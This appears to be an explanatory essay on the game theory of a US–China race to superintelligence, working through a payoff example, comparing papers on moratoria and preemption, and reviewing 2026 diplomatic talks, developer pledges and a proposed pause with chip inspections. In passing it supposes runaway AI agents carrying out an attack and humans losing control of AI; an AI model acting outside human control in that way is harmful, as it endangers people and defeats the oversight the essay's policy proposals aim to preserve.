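In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's own interest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that even an enormous shared danger does not stop a race. A simplified example shows how both can be right.

Two equal states each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to each. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, the figure Roussel and colleagues use. A state that races against a paused rival always wins. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning.

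| A state's choice | Payoff if its rival pauses | Payoff if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | −0.15 × C |
| Race | 0.85 − 0.15 × C | 0.425 − 0.15 × C |

If the rival pauses, pausing is better whenever C is above about 2.3. If the rival races, the state faces the same risk of catastrophe either way, so racing is better by 0.425 however large C is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race already under way, where each player expects the other to speed up. It contrasts this with a model by Abraham and colleagues in which the players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can be stable.

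Roussel and colleagues also allow for uncertainty about who will win. If a state that pauses still has a 10 per cent chance of beating a rival that races, C no longer cancels out, and pausing is better even against that rival if C is above about 22. But near parity, racing is often the only stable outcome in their model, because cutting corners gives a state its best chance of getting ahead.

*Against racing to AGI* objects to treating the rival's choice as fixed, because one state's decision to race makes the other more likely to race. A smaller prize for winning also makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. In the example, if a safe winner gives 0.3 to the loser and keeps 0.7, a mutual pause can hold when C is above about 0.6 instead of 2.3. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recommends sharing the prize in this way, along with liability for unsafe deployment. However,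 a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise to share.

The two papers make different predictions about accidents. Roussel and colleagues expect growing fear of losing control to make a moratorium more likely, while *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that small disasters will change little. The incidents of 2026 led to talks and some temporary pauses by companies, but not to a moratorium.

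### Where talks stood going into December 2026

In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The channel could help one government assure the other that an attack by runaway AI agents was not deliberate. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end.

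The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this, and that Trump opposes any international rules that would "control or stifle" the technology. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the leaders were expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

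*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI pledged to match it.

The AI Futures Project has proposed a fuller agreement, called Plan A, in which America and China pause from 2035 to 2040. The table compares all three with the conditions in Gan's game.

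| Condition | US–China talks | Developers' commitments | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rivals stop advancing | No | No | Yes, for five years |
| Monitoring can find a secret advance | No inspections | Partly, at two American companies | Inspectors count chips and audit data centres |
| There is enough time to respond | Not addressed | Not addressed | Uncertain |

The time to respond may be shorter than in Gan's main example. That example assumes the follower has the research capacity that 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would provide, but estimates of China's compute range from about a sixteenth to a seventh of America's. For followers in that range, Gan's figures imply a catch-up time of about eight to nine months, and cooperation could no longer be sustained after about four to nine months. A five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new compute. If compute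 stopped growing, the time to respond would stop shrinking. Plan A's inspectors could check such a limit because they would already be counting chips.
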